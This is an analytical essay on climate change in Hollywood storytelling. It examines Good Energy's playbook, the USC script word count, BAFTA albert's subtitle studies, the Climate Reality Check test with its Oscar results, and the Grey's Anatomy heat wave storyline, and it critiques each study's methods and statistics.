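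- further visits to the writers' room, with outside experts if the writers want them
- a world-building document that imagines the weather, buildings, clothes and food in the story's setting
- a script review, which checks the facts and looks for places where climate could come in

In its main service, a "Climate Lens analysis", Good Energy reviews an existing project along the lines of Joyner's questions, with access to more than 100 experts. It recommends the analysis especially for projects that have nothing to do with climate.

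The consultants try hard not to behave like campaigners. In Lately's *Hollywood's climate consultant*, Joyner said they give creative notes only when the writer asks, because nobody likes being told how to do their job.

Joyner told Roberts that most of Good Energy's funding comes from climate philanthropy, so donors are in effect subsidising advice to studios. Hollywood, Health & Society charges writers nothing. A fee is likely to put off writers who have never considered climate change, the ones Good Energy most needs to reach, though the free first visit helps.

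Joyner names two productions that she or her organisation worked on. *Madam Secretary* predates Good Energy. For *Extrapolations* (2023), an Apple TV drama set in a warming future, Good Energy worked with scientists to establish what each location would be like with three degrees of warming. Joyner also praises shows such as *Hacks* and *Dead to Me* as examples for other writers to follow, but does not claim to have advised on them.

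The writers of both productions had chosen climate change as their subject before the consultants arrived. Maggio already had his episode in mind, and Scott Z. Burns, who created *Extrapolations*, wanted from the start to make a show about the climate. Burns is also one of Good Energy's advisers and a close friend of Joyner's. The advice probably made both stories more accurate, and it gave *Madam Secretary* a character with details from a real person's life. But the playbook is meant to get climate into scripts that would otherwise leave it out, and Good Energy didn't do that in either case.

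### The charge of activism

Working writers seem to have liked the playbook, though most of the evidence comes from friends. August, who had been a guest at Emmett's wedding, told his audience of screenwriters that the site was designed so that "you can just fall into it". He recommended adding small climate details without announcing them, since the studio might never notice. His main worry was that Hollywood would now see *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 satire in which a comet stands for climate change, as the way to make a climate film.

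Others were hostile. In *Non-profit demands Hollywood create MORE climate change content*, published on the conservative site The Post Millennial, Nightingale presented the launch as activists complaining that Hollywood wasn't doing enough for them. The word "demands" is wrong, because Good Energy has no power over any writer and gives the playbook away. It is fair to call the people behind it activists, since Joyner calls herself one and Bloomberg Philanthropies, in its announcement, looked forward to stories that would "grow public support and motivate decisionmakers".

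A better objection came from people who share the group's aims. The hosts of Lately compared its work to product placement, which one of them dislikes as "a little bit sneaky", and they expected some listeners to worry about art that serves an agenda. The comparison is only partly fair. A car company pays to put its car in a film, whereas Good Energy pays the production nothing and may charge it a fee, so the writer has no financial reason to accept a suggestion. But viewers still don't know that a campaign group suggested the line, and August's advice not to announce it would do little to reassure them.

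One of Joyner's two replies is that others have done the same for decades with far more money. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy Can Help Rewrite Hollywood’s Script on the Climate Crisis* (2024), she mentions the film unit Shell set up in the 1930s, the gas appliances the American Gas Association paid for on Julia Child's cookery show, and the Defense Department's long-running Hollywood programme. These examples make a good case for competing with them, but don't answer someone who objects to all such influence.

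Her other reply appeals to realism. She told TheWrap that a modern script without mobile phones would look strange, and that scripts without the climate are starting to look strange too. Fortenberry puts it more sharply: "If climate isn't in your story, it's science fiction."

Realism is a good argument for showing heat, floods and smoke where they really occur, but a much weaker one for having characters talk about them. Joyner told Lately that more than 70% of American adults worry about the climate but only about one in eight discuss it in a given week, so realistic characters would mostly keep quiet. Joyner wants them to speak up because she hopes viewers will then do the same. That may well be a good goal, but realism can't justify it, because it requires characters to behave better than real people do.

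### Good Energy since the launch

In May 2024 Joyner told Roberts that Good Energy had the equivalent of about eight full-time staff, though only three people worked full time. Between 10 and 15 people worked on its projects at any time. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation had joined Bloomberg and Walton as a funder, but money was still the main constraint. She had expected Hollywood to be harder to break into than climate philanthropy, but it was easier.

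Her appeal to funders relies on precedents that are weaker than she suggests. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy she credits Hollywood with a pivotal role in cutting alcohol-related driving deaths by 30% in six years, although nobody can say how much of that drop the designated-driver campaign caused. She also told Roberts that demand for Good Energy's help exceeds what it can supply, and that it works with "all of the streamers and networks". She is in a position to know, but she was also asking for money, and working with a network can mean anything from one workshop to a rewritten season.

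*Good Energy Playbook*, by YEA! Impact, a contractor that worked on the launch, reports that more than 50 organisations supported the playbook and that the group's social media posts reached over nine million users in 2022. Far fewer people than that write for film and television, so nearly all of those users were outside the playbook's intended audience.

Donald Trump, who has called climate change a hoax, returned to the presidency in January 2025, giving studios that feared a backlash more reason to worry. Sustainable Brands' *Impact Entertainment* describes an older version of this fear, that audiences would turn on a climate story if it got any of the science wrong. Industry bodies have continued their climate work anyway. The Producers Guild of America has published a sustainability toolkit that covers some of the same ground as the playbook. One of its pages, *Character Dimensions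 in a Climate Context*, points out that a character with air conditioning and savings will experience a heat wave differently from one with neither.

In July 2026 the Television Academy held an online workshop linked to the toolkit, with Fortenberry as a guest. According to the Television Academy's *New Strategies for Complex Climate Storytelling* (2026), the main speaker, Jessie Keyt of New York University, argues that the usual three-act story about a lone hero works against the climate, and that writers need other structures. Keyt asks far more of writers than Good Energy does. Guides and workshops are cheap to produce, so their survival does not show that studios are still buying scripts that include climate.

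Films wholly about climate change reached audiences in 2026, but studios had probably committed to them well before. Marketplace reported that one, *Digger*, starring Tom Cruise, flopped. Another, *A Statement*, got generally good festival reviews, although Heatmap News' *There Are Suddenly a Lot of Climate Movies* (2026) quotes a critic who found it "preachy, humorless, and unenlightening". One flop and one bad review are weak evidence, but they illustrate why Good Energy puts so much effort into small mentions of climate change in other people's stories.

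When August asked how she would know whether the playbook had worked, Joyner said she would look at the kinds of climate story being told and at how often climate words appeared in scripts, a count Good Energy had commissioned from USC. The count covers the whole industry, so it would rise if Good Energy succeeded, but also if a bad hurricane season had prompted more writers to think about climate. Good Energy could get better evidence from its own script reviews, if the writers let it publish what changed after its advice.

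## The USC study of climate words in 37,453 scripts

Joyner's benchmark for the playbook was a count that had already given advocates their best-known statistic, that 2.8% of scripts contain a climate-related word. Giaccardi, Rogers and Rosenthal (2022) did the count for *A Glaring Absence* at the Norman Lear Center, with support from Good Energy and the Walton Family Foundation. The study is good evidence that characters in American films and television rarely mentioned the climate in the late 2010s. The researchers also concluded that audiences wanted characters to mention it, but the study is much weaker evidence for that.

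### How the count worked

The Lear Center keeps a database of more than 141,000 film and television transcripts. The researchers searched the transcripts of 31,693 television episodes and 5,760 films from 2016 to 2020. They believe this covers the vast majority of scripted entertainment that reached the US market in those years.

The researchers started with 66 search terms recommended by Good Energy and advisers. After testing these, they kept 36, which range from "climate change" and "greenhouse gas" to loose phrases such as "save the planet" and "ice caps". The search also caught variants, so "fracking" covered "frack" and "fracked". Several of the dropped terms, including "climate anxiety" and "planet is burning", never came up, so leaving them out did not change the result. A script counted if it contained at least one of the 36 terms.

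The study used a generous list of climate words, which pushes the share up. Good Energy had an interest in a low number, since it would support the case for its services, but a group trying to engineer one would have chosen a short, strict list.

### What the researchers found

The search found 1,772 mentions in 1,046 scripts. "Climate change" appeared in 0.6% of scripts. Good Energy's *Research Findings* gives the figure as just under 0.56%, or about 210 scripts in five years. The three most common terms were "climate change" (352 mentions), "fracking" (336) and "global warming" (273), which together made up more than half the total. The only other terms with more than 100 mentions were "save the planet" (134) and "carbon dioxide" (129).

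The share varied a good deal between networks.

| Network or service | Scripts with a climate word |
|---|---|
| NatGeo (cable) | 14.6% |
| CBS (broadcast) | 7.5% |
| Showtime (cable) | 6.8% |
| HBO Max (streaming) | 6.4% |
| NBC and ABC (broadcast) | 4.5% each |
| Netflix (streaming) | 3.2% |
| Fox (broadcast) | 2.7% |
| The CW (broadcast) | 0.6% |

One show with interested writers can move a network a long way up the table, so the ranking doesn't reliably show how much each company cares. NatGeo comes first because of seven episodes of one science fiction series, *Mars*. If those seven episodes are 14.6% of its scripts, the database holds only about 48 NatGeo scripts. Of CBS's 241 mentions, 94 came from 20 episodes of *Madam Secretary*, more than any other broadcast network had in total. *The Politician* and *BoJack Horseman* accounted for nearly a third of Netflix's mentions.

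The researchers also searched for seven kinds of extreme weather, such as droughts, floods and hurricanes, and found 4,108 mentions, though words like "flood" and "hurricane" have many uses unrelated to weather. Only 10% of the mentions were in episodes that also contained a climate word. The figure was 18.3% for droughts and 5.3% for hurricanes. The researchers note that even 10% probably overstates how often a script linked the two, because the words only had to occur in the same episode. Still, 10% is more than three times the share for scripts in general, so climate words do seem to appear more often in episodes that mention extreme weather.

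Another published figure can't be right. The researchers state that 8% of climate mentions appeared alongside an individual climate action, such as carpooling or driving an electric car, and that this happened in 236 scripts. That would require at least 236 such mentions, which is already 13% of the 1,772 total. The error doesn't affect the 2.8%, but it's best not to quote the 8%.

### What the count cannot show

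Nobody checked whether the mentions had anything to do with climate change, according to a footnote in the study. A superhero who vows to save the planet from aliens counts. So does an astronaut running out of air who worries about carbon dioxide, and a pilot who gives a height above sea level. "Save the planet", "carbon dioxide" and "sea level" together account for 352 mentions, the same number as "climate change". Science fiction was also the most common sub-genre among the 1,046 scripts with a mention, accounting for 157 of them. Reading a random sample of a hundred mentions would have shown how large the problem was. A count of AI words would have a worse version of it, since so much science fiction features robots.

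The count also misses climate content that doesn't use the searched words. The solar panels in *A Quiet Place*, the playbook's example of placement, would not register. Good Energy praises the girl's panic attack in *Big Little Lies* but laments on the same page that nobody said "climate anxiety". An allegory can also avoid all of the words. Good Energy's example of a film that tackles climate strongly is *Don't Look Up*, a satire about a comet, though it came out after the period studied.

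The total also includes scripts that could hardly have mentioned climate change, such as a Tudor court drama or a fantasy with dragons, and they lower the share. The researchers don't say how many there were. If three scripts in ten were of this kind, the 1,046 would be 4% of the rest, and if half were, 5.6%. Either way, the great majority of stories that could have mentioned the climate did not. These scripts matter more for Good Energy's target of a climate reference in half of all scripts. If three in ten couldn't include one, 71% of the rest would need a climate reference to meet the target.

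The study also counts every script that mentions climate change equally, however much the story deals with it. In *The Big Bang Theory*, Raj says he sponsors the penguins at the zoo because they are losing their homes to global warming and his car does about seven miles to the gallon. That episode counts as one script, the same as an episode of *Madam Secretary* about climate refugees. Counting mentions instead of scripts does not solve this. Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Is the Backdrop to Our Lives* describes a study of films that counted six mentions in the horror comedy *Happy Death Day*, because a student relives the same day and keeps meeting an activist who wants to stop global warming. A person has to watch a story to judge how much it does with the subject, which is the idea behind Good Energy's *The Climate Reality Check*, a two-question test for films.

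These faults push the count in different directions, and none is large enough to change the finding that few scripts mention climate change. Almost nobody says "climate change" by accident, so about 0.6% is a reasonable lower bound for spoken references. The upper bound is 2.8% plus any scripts whose characters referred to it only in other words. Even if those scripts doubled the 2.8%, about 94 in every 100 scripts would still have no reference. A keyword count is crude, but it takes little effort, and anyone with the transcripts and the word list can repeat it. It is good enough to distinguish almost no references from many, but much less useful for distinguishing 3% from 4%.

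### Reach is not demand

The researchers found few mentions, but those mentions reached large audiences. Viewers watched television episodes containing a climate word more than 1.2 billion times, and 100 films that used one together earned over $8.6 billion at the box office. The researchers conclude from this that climate content is "far from alienating audiences".

The figures don't show audience demand for climate content. The 16.4 million people who heard a joke about penguins on *The Big Bang Theory* were watching because they liked the show. Most of the 100 films contained a single mention, which ticket buyers could not have known was there, and some of the mentions presumably referred to superheroes' work rather than to the climate. The figures do show that one line about the climate does not make a popular show fail, which is worth telling a nervous executive.

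The filmmaker Ted Balaker used the same numbers to argue the opposite in Shiny Herd's *Hollywood Thinks You Need More Movies About Climate Change*. He thinks the study understates how much climate messaging Americans receive, because the big networks mention climate most and one mention can reach millions. He also notes that films with a climate word grossed about $86 million on average, against about $12 million for films in general. Balaker is right that a share of scripts is not a share of viewing, but 1.2 billion viewings spread over some 258 million American adults is fewer than five each in five years, or about one a year. The researchers lacked audience figures for 40% of the scripts, mostly streaming and foreign ones, so the true number is higher. Doubling it would still give only about two a year, and that count includes jokes. The difference in box office arises because expensive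 action films make more money than other films and are more likely to have plots about saving the planet.

Balaker's better objection is that the study leaves out everything unscripted. Two years later, the USC Office of Sustainability's *Climate Change in Unscripted Television* filled part of that gap. It reports a search of 200,000 hours of such programmes over six months, which found more than 28,000 sustainability-related words, or about one every seven hours, chiefly in home shows, documentary series and food shows. Only 4% of them were "climate change", or roughly one every 180 hours. Balaker also wrongly writes that 75% of Americans are "alarmed" about climate change. The 75% includes people who are merely cautious, and about a third are alarmed.

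### The survey of 2,003 adults

In late 2021 the researchers also surveyed 2,003 American adults through an online panel, asking whether they would like to see fictional television shows and films with climate themes. About half (48%) answered "some" or "very much", 30% were neutral and 23% said very little or not at all.

But the 2,003 respondents came from only about three-quarters of the public. Yale researchers sort Americans into six groups by their views on global warming: the Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive. Applicants first answered four questions that placed them in a group, and the study's researchers turned away anyone in the last three. They explain that the remaining groups are a growing majority, and the most likely to act on climate and to welcome climate stories. Choosing respondents partly because they are likely to welcome climate stories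 is a serious flaw in a study of whether the audience welcomes them.

The people surveyed represent about three quarters of adults, and 48% of them wanted climate stories. If nobody in the excluded quarter did, the figure for all adults would be 36%. That assumption is a little harsh, because the Disengaged mostly know little about global warming and don't necessarily object to hearing about it. If the excluded groups were half as keen as the rest, the figure would be 42%. Something around 40% is still a large audience, but smaller than the headline's "nearly half".

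People often drop this qualification when they quote the result. The researchers say they will call their respondents "audience members" from then on, and Norman Lear Center's *Climate & Media Research Highlights* uses the same phrase, reporting that almost half of "audience members surveyed" want climate storylines. In one place the researchers also write that 48% want to see more climate stories, but the question didn't ask about more. Someone content with the present number could truthfully have answered "some". Saying yes to a survey also doesn't commit anyone to watching, and a studio wants to know what people will choose to watch.

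Among people with high hope of solving the problem, 76% wanted climate stories, compared with 32% of those with low hope. (The text gives the hopeful as 3.5 times more likely to want them, but these percentages make it about 2.4.) This fits the advocates' wish for stories that go beyond doom, but it doesn't show that hopeful stories would attract people with low hope, who may not want to watch anything about the subject.

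The survey's most convincing finding is that most respondents couldn't name a portrayal of the climate crisis in fiction. When the researchers asked for a strong or weak example, 68% gave some version of "I don't know". The title people named most, as both a good and a bad example, was *The Day After Tomorrow*, then 17 years old. The second was *2012*, in which the disasters fulfil a Mayan prophecy and have nothing to do with the climate. The screening makes the finding stronger, because these respondents were the Americans most likely to notice a climate story.

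### Cake and climate change on British television

BAFTA albert, the environmental project of the British film and television academy, ran an earlier count on British television. It obtained a year of subtitles from the BBC, ITV, Channel 4 and Sky and had the consultancy Deloitte search them. *Subtitles to Save the World* (2019) covered 128,719 programmes, excluding BBC News. "Climate change" appeared 3,125 times, compared with 2,488 for "zombie" and 46,043 for "cake".

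The cake comparison is good publicity but a poor measure of climate coverage, because nobody knows how often television should mention cake. The same goes for the USC finding that "dog" was almost 13 times as common as all 36 climate terms combined. The comparison albert made with money, which was mentioned 383,509 times, is more useful. Money comes up naturally when people on television discuss food, furniture or clothes, and albert wanted the environment to come up in the same way.

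albert did some things better than USC. Its researchers made spot checks, and found that 90% of the words had the expected meaning. In 2020 they tried a fairer denominator. They picked out programmes that discussed subjects such as food, homes or travel, where the environment might reasonably arise, and counted how many also used an environmental term. About 18% used at least one and 6% at least three. As BAFTA albert's *Subtitles to Save the World* (2020) concedes, this still catches people who ask "What planet are you on?"

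albert also repeated its count twice, and the repeats show how easily a trend can mislead. The second count found four times as many mentions of "climate change" as the first, and albert presented it as a fourfold increase. But the broadcasters had handed over about twice as many subtitle files. The third, BAFTA albert's *Subtitles to Save the World* (2021), reported a 10% fall, and again there were many more files. The table works out the rates, using albert's corrected total for the middle year.

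| Data from | Subtitle files | "Climate change" | Per 1,000 files | "Cake" per 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2017 to Aug 2018 | 128,719 | 3,125 | 24 | 358 |
| Sept 2018 to Aug 2019 | 261,576 | 14,068 | 54 | 352 |
| Jan to Dec 2020 | 389,321 | 12,715 | 33 | 343 |

The rate at which cake was mentioned hardly changed in three years, which suggests that the files are roughly comparable from year to year. Mentions of climate change a little more than doubled, then fell by about 39%, far more than the 10% albert announced. albert blamed the pandemic, which filled airtime and forced channels to show repeats, and that probably explains most of the fall. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the BBC's share of the files also grew, from 62% to 77%.

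Journalists have set the British and American counts side by side, although they measure different things. *How film and TV can help the climate change battle* (Randolph, 2022), written for the news agency AFP, is one example. The British count, by albert, covers mentions across nearly all television, including documentaries, cookery and weather shows, while the American figure of 2.8% is a share of scripted dramas, comedies and films. The closest they come to a common measure is the rate of the phrase "climate change", which came up about 9 times per 1,000 American scripts in 2016–2020 and 33 times per 1,000 British files in 2020. Because so many of the British programmes were factual, we can infer little about the two countries' writers from this gap.

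### Whether anyone has counted again

The British series of reports seems to have stopped. BAFTA used to describe it as annual, but in 2025 BAFTA albert's web page *Subtitles to Save the World* still listed the 2021 report as the "third and latest". It has been replaced by a form on which six broadcasters agreed to record, from January 2025, the genre and climate themes of their programmes and how prominent those themes were (BAFTA albert, *UK Broadcasters Take Major Step Forward on Climate Content*, 2024).

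Recording how prominent each climate reference is would distinguish the penguin joke from the refugee plot, which a word search cannot do. However, the broadcasters assess their own programmes after publicly pledging to include more climate content, and albert plans to publish only anonymised results. BAFTA albert (2025) promised a separate report on climate content in 2026, but no results from the forms appear to be public yet. The broadcasters renewed their pledge in November 2026, as C21Media's *Bafta Albert calls Climate Content Pledge ‘vital’ as COP31 talks collapse* (2026) reported.

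USC's script count appears to have had no follow-up. The Norman Lear Center still gives the 2.8% figure in its list of climate research and mentions no second count, and Hollywood, Health & Society's *Climate Crisis* page gives the same figure. USC's later work covers unscripted television and plastic on screen, and includes a searchable collection of other people's studies. USC Public Exchange's *Entertainment Media and Climate Change Database Trends* (2024) introduces that collection.

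This omission is strange because the researchers called their study a baseline, and repeating it should take fairly little work. The transcripts and the word list already exist, and the headline share doesn't require looking up genres and audiences by hand, which was the slow part of the original study. Good Energy also needs a new count to know how close it is to its goal, which Nexus Media News gives as half of all scripts by 2027, three years earlier than the date Joyner has given elsewhere. The existing count stops in 2020, more than a year before the playbook came out.

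## The Climate Reality Check, a two-question test for films

In 2024, Good Energy and Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, then an English professor at Colby College, published a test that uses a human viewer instead of the word search. The viewer asks whether climate change exists in the world of the story and whether a character knows it does. A film passes if the answer to both questions is yes.

The Climate Reality Check is modeled on the Bechdel-Wallace test of women in film, which the cartoonist Alison Bechdel got from her friend Liz Wallace and published in a comic strip in the 1980s. A film passes if at least two female characters talk to each other about something other than a man. Passing doesn't depend on a film being good, so the test is a poor way to judge any single film. It became famous because so many films fail it even though it is easy to pass.

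According to its website, The Climate Reality Check, the test applies only to stories set on Earth in the present, recent past or future, which excludes high fantasy and stories set on other planets or in the distant past. This avoids a fault in the USC count, which included stories that could hardly have mentioned climate change.

### How one line gets *Barbie* through

*Barbie* was among the first films to pass, because of a single line in which a teenage girl tells Barbie that she is "killing the planet" with her "glorification of rampant consumerism". Good Energy acknowledges that nobody says "climate change" but thinks the line evokes it, although the girl could just as well have meant plastic waste.

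So a film can pass with half a sentence, and a pass shows almost nothing about how much the film does with the subject. A writer could turn a fail into a pass in a minute. Schneider-Mayerson told Texas Public Radio (2024) that the test is "an incredibly low bar", and that the share of films that pass is still shockingly low.

Applying the test also takes more judgement than its two short questions suggest. *Marriage Story*, a divorce drama, passed partly because the husband always turns the lights off when he leaves a room. Yet in WHYY's *There’s a new ‘Climate Reality Check’ test*, Schneider-Mayerson explains that installing solar panels or going vegetarian may not count unless the film links it to climate change. People also turn lights off to save money, so the coders seem to have been generous, which makes the low pass rates more convincing.

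### The Colby study of 250 films

The largest use of the test so far is Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues' study of popular films released from 2013 to 2022. According to Central Maine, a local news site, he and four Colby students took the 25 eligible films from each year with the most ratings on the film website IMDb. They used the number of ratings to measure popularity because box office receipts would have missed films made for streaming. For this study they also left out films set before 2006 or after 2100.

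Climate change existed in the world of 32 of the 250 films (12.8%). In 24 of those (9.6% of the total), a character also knew about it, so those films passed. It came up in two or more scenes in only nine films (3.6%) in ten years. One film that passed was *Justice League*, in which Aquaman tells Batman that he doesn't mind if the oceans rise. Whittle's *Hollywood movies rarely reflect climate change crisis* (2024) reports that *San Andreas*, about an earthquake, and *The Meg*, about a giant shark, both failed. Other environmental problems, such as air pollution and deforestation, appeared in 19.2% of the films, according to Rice University's *New study reveals climate change’s limited presence in popular films*.

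Climate change existed in 8% of the films from 2013 to 2017 and 17.6% of those from 2018 to 2022, and the share that passed the test rose from 5.6% to 13.6%. Each period had 125 films, so the first increase was from 10 films to 22. If nothing had really changed, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a hundred. The rise is therefore probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

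### Higher box office

Studios are most likely to remember the finding about money. Of the 220 films released in cinemas, the 20 that passed the test earned an average of $429 million each, compared with $390 million for the 194 with no climate change in them. Good Energy and Colby conclude that including climate change in films "is profitable".

Profit is what remains after costs, and these are ticket sales, so the figures can't show that. Nor can they show that the climate content sold the tickets. It is only a correlation, and several other differences between the films could explain it:

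- Superhero films passed more often than other films, with an aware character in 15% of them against 8%, and they tend to sell a lot of tickets.
- Science fiction and adventure films were more likely to have environmental themes than comedies and dramas, and they usually have bigger budgets and more advertising.
- Passing films came disproportionately from the later years. Ticket prices were higher then, but the pandemic also closed cinemas, so this could push the comparison either way.

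A single film can also shift the averages substantially. Only 20 films passed, so replacing one that earned $880 million with one that earned $100 million would erase the $39 million gap. Comparing films of the same genre, budget and year would be fairer, but 20 passing films would yield very few pairs.

The Ethos' *Hollywood Is Finally Facing the Climate Crisis Head-On* (2026) makes a weaker version of the same claim. It points out that the five nominated films that acknowledged climate change earned nearly $1 billion together, and concludes that climate storytelling sells. But most of that money came from *Jurassic World Rebirth*, which people went to see for the dinosaurs.

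### Three years of Oscar nominees

Since 2024, Good Energy has applied the test every year to the films nominated for Academy Awards. Few are eligible. In 2026, the team narrowed 50 films to 16, according to the entertainment site mxdwn.

In 2024, three of the 13 eligible films passed: *Barbie*, *Nyad* and a *Mission: Impossible* film. The *Mission: Impossible* film is mainly about a rogue AI, so it would have a much stronger claim to pass an equivalent test for AI. In 2025, only *The Wild Robot* passed, out of ten eligible films. Planetizen (2025) counts 11, but the test's website lists ten by name. In 2026, Good Energy announced that a record five films had passed: *Arco*, *Bugonia*, *Jurassic World Rebirth*, *The Lost Bus* and *Sirāt*.

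With so few films, it is best to treat each year as a small sample from a larger pool of similar films and ask which underlying pass rates would fit the result. If half of all such films would pass, the share passing in samples of 13 would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 13), or 13.9 percentage points. About 95% of samples would fall within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, a range that starts at 22.8%. The actual result, 23.1%, is just inside that range, so 50% is about the highest rate that fits. The same method gives a lowest rate of about 8%. The table shows these two limits, called the 95% interval, for each year.

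| Oscars | Eligible films | Passed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 | 3 | 23% | 8% to 50% |
| 2025 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 2026, as announced | 16 | 5 | 31% | 14% to 56% |
| 2026, counting only films that met both conditions | 16 | 4 | 25% | 10% to 49% |

The three announced results show no trend, since a constant pass rate anywhere from 14% to 40% would fit them all. The jump from 2025 to 2026 could easily be luck. Six of the 26 films tested in those two years passed. If the 26 were split at random into groups of ten and 16, there would be more than a 20% chance that the group of ten had one passing film or none.

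The table has two rows for 2026 because Good Energy seems to have relaxed its rule. According to The Ethos, *Sirāt* met only the first condition, since no character names the problem. In the Colby study, a film like that counted as a partial pass. Without *Sirāt*, the result for 2026 is 25%, two points above 2024. That gap depends on *Godzilla Minus One*, which Good Energy counted among the 13 eligible films in 2024 although it takes place in Japan just after the Second World War. Without that film, 2024 also comes to 25%, and 2026 is not a record.

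People also disagree about which films should pass. A reviewer for Yale Climate Connections, in an article that Good Good Good republished as *A record number of Oscar-nominated films acknowledge climate change this year*, thinks that neither *Bugonia* nor *Jurassic World Rebirth* takes climate change seriously. In *Bugonia*, an alien delivers the environmental lesson in the closing minutes. The reviewer would have passed *One Battle After Another*, in which Good Energy found only passing references. Between two and six nominees passed in 2026, depending on whose judgement one follows.

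The Oscars are also an unrepresentative sample of what Hollywood makes. Good Energy regretted a downturn in 2025, but Grist called that year a breakout for climate cinema. Grist was referring to films such as *Dune: Part Two* and *Flow*, which treat climate change as metaphor and are set in worlds the test excludes, and *Twisters*, which received no Oscar nominations.

### The aim of half by 2027

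Joyner's goal of a 50% pass rate by 2027 has several versions. The one on the test's website covers eligible Oscar nominees, and only one ceremony is left to meet it. If 16 films are eligible again, at least eight will have to pass. The chance of that is about 9% if the true pass rate is the 31% announced for 2026, and about 2% if it is 23%, the average over all three years.

Forecasting from the release schedule has not worked well either. In March 2026 the Yale Climate Connections reviewer saw no upcoming film that might deal with climate change at length, but *Digger*, with Tom Cruise as an oil tycoon, came out that autumn. Heatmap News expects *A Statement* early in 2027, which is probably too late for the next Oscars. The reviewer also noted that several likely nominees, including *The Odyssey* and the last *Dune* film, won't be eligible for the test.

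Good Energy may still reach its target by chance. Eight passes out of 16 would be consistent with an underlying rate as low as 28%, so that result would not show that half of such films now acknowledge climate change.

### The case for a crude test

Defenders of the test could reasonably answer that it was never meant to be precise. Joyner told Froio, in *'Climate Reality Check' Challenges Representation of Climate Change in Hollywood*, that she wanted something any writer, viewer or researcher could use. The team spent about two years on the test and interviewed more than 200 screenwriters, executives and experts. The two questions are easy to remember, and applying them requires only watching the film, whereas the USC count needed a database of transcripts.

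The test also draws press coverage. Rice University's *Shaping climate conversations* lists the Associated Press, NPR, *Variety*, *The Hollywood Reporter* and the *Los Angeles Times* among the outlets that covered the two reports of 2024. Each year's Oscars provide new films to test, and the sample is so small that the result is almost certain to change. Journalists covered the fall in 2025 as well as the record in 2026. The test is a very efficient way to get people talking about climate change on screen, since it takes only a few weeks of watching films.

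Treating the test's publicity as measurement leads to bad comparisons. When a Los Angeles Times columnist (2024) thought three films out of 13 (23%) was not very many, Joyner called it a great start and pointed to USC's 2.8%. But the 2.8% came from a word search of everything scripted, and the 23% came from people watching a few eligible nominees. The two numbers would differ even if Hollywood had not changed.

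Bechdel called the climate test "long overdue", but she worries that screenwriters will add mentions by rote, as they did with "strong female characters", and that this could be counterproductive. The Colby study also measured the share of films in which climate change comes up in at least two scenes, a threshold that one token line would not meet. Good Energy could partly address her concern by reporting that share each year beside the pass rate.

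### Whether outreach changed what reached the screen

The best evidence that films have changed is the rise in the Colby study, but the playbook can't have caused it. The rise is between films released in 2013–2017 and those released in 2018–2022, and the playbook came out in April 2022. A film usually takes years to get from script to cinema, so writers had finished nearly all of these before then. Good Energy had existed since July 2019, but it was very small, and many of the films were already in production. Other groups, such as NRDC, may have helped a little. Worse fires and storms, the 2019 school strikes, writers' own worries and the growth of streaming are at least as likely to have caused the rise. The study found that streaming studios were twice as likely as traditional ones to feature climate change.

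USC and Good Energy have now repeated their script count. Marketplace reports that 3.2% of scripts contained a climate term, up 14% from the first count. According to *Κλιματική κρίση / «Πρωταγωνιστεί» σε ταινίες και σειρές αλλά κάτι λείπει* (2026), an article on the Greek news site tvxs.gr, the new count covers 35,120 scripts from 2021 to 2024, though Marketplace gives 2020 as the starting year. Most of those years fall after the playbook's release, so the new count is a fairer test of the playbook than the Colby study.

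The share rose by four scripts in every thousand, or about 140 scripts in all. Seven series with 20 episodes each that mention climate change would account for the rise, and *Madam Secretary* alone supplied 20 to the first count. Growth in production, which Cynthia Littleton of *Variety* credited for the rise, doesn't by itself raise the share of scripts that mention climate change. The playbook might have contributed, but Hollywood is clearly still far from including a climate reference in half of all scripts. Joyner told Froio that a writer once warned her never to pitch abortion or climate change, and that this has changed dramatically since. That may be true of what writers now dare to pitch, but the scripts have changed much less.

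The passing films provide little evidence about whether outreach caused them to pass. In its write-ups of the 2024 and 2025 winners, Good Energy praises the films but doesn't claim to have advised on any. *Jurassic World Rebirth* took part in Universal's GreenerLight programme, which starts at script development. That is a documented link between outreach and a film that passed, but the programme also covers how a production is run, so taking part may not have changed the script.

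Settling the matter would require comparing scripts written with advice to scripts written without it. Matching scripts by genre, setting, network and year would help, but Good Energy's clients would still have been more interested in climate than other writers before they got advice.

Good Energy could avoid this problem by choosing at random which writers' rooms to offer its free visits. Readers who didn't know which scripts had been offered a visit would then apply the two questions to the final drafts. Scripts whose writers declined a visit would still count in the group that was offered one. If about 14% of scripts would pass anyway and a visit raised that to 30%, the trial would need around 100 scripts in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot for a small organisation, but a large studio or streaming service could supply them over a few years.

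## The Grey's Anatomy heat wave storyline

*Grey's Anatomy*, ABC's long-running hospital drama, aired a two-part story about a heat wave in Seattle in November 2024 and March 2025. It is one of the few climate storylines with public information about both how it was written and how it affected viewers. The conservation group Rare tested the first episode and found that it taught people about the dangers of heat and made them more worried. The public summaries don't include the size of these effects. It is harder to credit climate advocates with the storyline, because the writers wanted one before the advocates arrived.

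### How the writers met their advisers

The twentieth season of *Grey's Anatomy* ended with a massive wildfire. Showrunner Meg Marinis told the Hollywood Climate Summit that the writers wanted to continue that story and "just didn't want to pretend that never existed". According to the Los Angeles Times' *America is moving backward on climate. Here’s how Hollywood can help*, Adam Umhoefer, an executive at the foundation of the talent agency CAA, heard from a friend in the writers' room that the writers were looking for a climate story. He connected them with Rewrite the Future, NRDC's script consulting programme.

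Umhoefer had co-founded an initiative, Green Screen, to make such introductions for CAA's clients and others in the industry. He says he is "kind of operating as an agent for climate". A talent agency suits this role because its agents talk to writers about unfinished work and can hear of an opening while a script can still change, whereas a campaign group often learns about a storyline when it airs. Writers also know that an agency benefits when their shows do well, so its introductions are easier to trust than a call from a stranger. Jay Winsten needed Grant Tinker for much the same reason.

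Daniel Hinerfeld, the director of Rewrite the Future, told NRDC that his staff first study a show and think about where climate change could affect its characters and setting, then bring the writers ideas, questions and research.

The storyline would probably have happened without Umhoefer, although the Los Angeles Times suggests it might not have. The writers were already looking for a climate story, and the show had drawn on the same real heat wave for an earlier episode, "Hotter Than Hell", which Nexus Media News described. NRDC may well have made the new episodes more accurate or more ambitious, but the newspaper does not identify any scene that changed on the group's advice.

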